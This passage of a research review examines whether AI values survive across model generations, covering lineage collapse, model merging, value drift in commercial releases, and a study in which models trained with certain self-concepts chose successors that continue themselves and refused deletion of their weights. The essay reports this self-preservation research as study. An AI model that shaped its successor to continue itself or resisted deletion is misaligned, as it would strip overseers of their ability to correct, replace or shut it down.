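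Rare items are much harder to preserve. If an item makes up one in 10,000 real samples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it. Gilestro studied knowledge and skills rather than goals. But if values behave similarly, a lineage of models could keep its everyday manners while losing a principle that matters only in rare emergencies.

Trained networks roughly follow this pattern. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each new copy on its predecessor's drawings. Within 15 generations, the copies went from drawing thirty kinds of digit to drawing one. When 10% of the training images were real, the copies kept drawing all thirty.

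Merging models can combine what different lineages have learned. Merging three specialists built on the same small language model produced a model that scored 65%, compared with 59% for the best specialist. Repeated merging was much less successful. Gilestro ran three lineages of a small Qwen model for six generations and taught each lineage one new skill per generation. Lineages that never merged reached 80% accuracy across the six skills. Lineages that had to merge with one another every generation fell from 65% to 27%, while those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66%. When merges that lowered a lineage's score could be rejected, the lineage did about as well as one that never merged.

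Merging did the most damage when the parent models had learned conflicting conventions, such as one answering a two-way question with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2". A merged model can't follow both conventions. Models that had trained apart for longer, but without such conflicts, merged without trouble. However, conflicts did not explain when the repeatedly merged lineages collapsed, since some collapsed before they acquired the conflicting skills. Models with opposed goals might be equally hard to merge, but these experiments did not test that.

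### Values across successive releases

The record for commercial models is longer but less controlled. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions about values. They placed the models' answers on ten scales, such as power, tradition and benevolence, along with the answers of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey.

In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, a model's answers became more tightly clustered over successive releases. Clustering measures how consistently one model answers, so this trend doesn't establish that AI values are settling down. A very consistent model may still disagree with its predecessor, and Zhang and colleagues found that the centre of the answers did shift from release to release.

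The spread also narrows less regularly than their summary suggests. On their measure, GPT-3.5-turbo scores 0.099, GPT-4o 0.116 and GPT-5 0.150, so the recent GPT models became less consistent. The GPT family shows a narrowing trend only if the comparison starts with GPT-2, which, unlike the later models, was not trained to follow instructions.

That later training seems to explain much of the result. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after it, and found that the answers became more concentrated and their centre moved. The direction depended on the company's methods. Qwen's training moved the model towards the human average, while Meta's training moved the early Llama models in a rather different direction.

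Companies also train on much of the same text and reward similar kinds of polite, positive answers. If models resemble one another because people keep making similar choices, the resemblance could end when people choose differently. The study is some evidence that values need not diverge widely when developers steer them, but it provides little evidence about whether successive models would keep their values without that steering.

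The developers have not kept models close to people in general either. The closed commercial models in the study's main comparison were on average 87% further from the human average than people typically are from one another. The study measured this distance from questionnaire answers, so it may not show up to the same degree in the models' behavior.

### What models choose for a successor

In the cases described so far, the models did not choose what they passed on. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) gave models that choice in several imagined situations. They trained five versions of each of five open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma-4-31B. Each version learned to use "I" for a different thing: its weights, the process now running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version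 explained what "I" referred to and when that thing would end, but contained no wishes or value judgments.

In one situation, the model has built a more capable successor that has no goals or preferences yet, and the old model will retire. It can train the successor to be a continuation of itself, to obey the old model, or to follow the human operator. In another, the model prepares training data that describe six self-concepts in equal amounts, and it may raise one of them to half the total. The table shows the percentage for each answer, averaged over the five models.

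| "I" refers to | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model | Successor follows the operator | Raises its own self-concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (base models) | 4 | 0 | 96 | Not applicable |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 | 77 |
| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 | 69 |
| Family | 48 | 8 | 43 | 88 |
| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 | 77 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 | 67 |

A new model can belong to the same family as its predecessor or have the same goal, but it can't have the same weights or be the same running process. Versions described in terms of a family or goal, which a successor could carry on, were much more likely to choose a continuation. They may have been protecting what they took to be themselves, or only repeating a description they had learned.

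Hao and Ho tried to separate these explanations by letting the models choose both what the successor would be like and whether to train it to identify with that. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences gave the successor the same feature in 94% to 98% of answers. They almost never gave it a different feature and trained it to identify with that one. This suggests that spreading the description was not their main aim.

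When Hao and Ho asked the base models about preferences and gave them no option to leave the matter to the operator, the models surprisingly kept their own in 98% of answers. The 96% in the table may therefore mean that base models defer to people when given that choice, not that they don't care what a successor wants.

Self-concepts also changed what the models would protect. Models trained to identify with their weights refused a maintainer's proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the base models did. But they agreed to a shutdown in 74% of answers if an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the base models. Omohundro expected agents to protect their goals because doing so helps achieve them. Here a similar tendency appeared after training that only taught the models what they were.

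All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice answers about imagined situations. No model had tools or built a real successor, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. A model's answers about whether it would shape its successor or defer may not match what it would do. Still, developers already describe their models in terms of weights, families, goals and preferences, so they could produce such tendencies without meaning to.

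### From ten generations to thousands

Even if a lineage's goals survived ten handovers from one generation to the next, researchers would learn little about whether they would survive thousands. Suppose each handover is equally risky and independent of the others. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 26% per handover. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 handovers without a failure.

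Small differences in how a trait declines also become large over many generations. In the owl experiment, the internal trace shrank by about 7% with each doubling of the number of generations. If that pattern continued, 45% of the trace would be left after 100 generations and about 35% after 1,000. If the trace instead kept shrinking by 1.5% per generation, its average rate over the last five generations, about 15% would be left after 100 and practically nothing after 1,000. Vo and colleagues say that ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually disappear.

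Removing people would also change the process. In these experiments, people supply the original model, the filters and the real data, and they decide when to stop. When Roe and colleagues stopped going back to the original model in preference training, traits that had mostly held steady began to grow. Gilestro simulated 60 agents for 80 generations and scored them only on how well they agreed. The agents settled confidently on a poor answer, which this scoring rule made almost certain. AIs in charge of their own succession could keep an outside standard if they wanted one, and might use error correction more carefully than people do, but current experiments don't show whether they would do either.

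Longer experiments could narrow the gap. Vo and colleagues suggest running lineages without the restart and replacing single chains with networks in which each model learns from several others. Researchers could afford to run hundreds of generations of very small models, but models that small may have little that anyone would call a goal.
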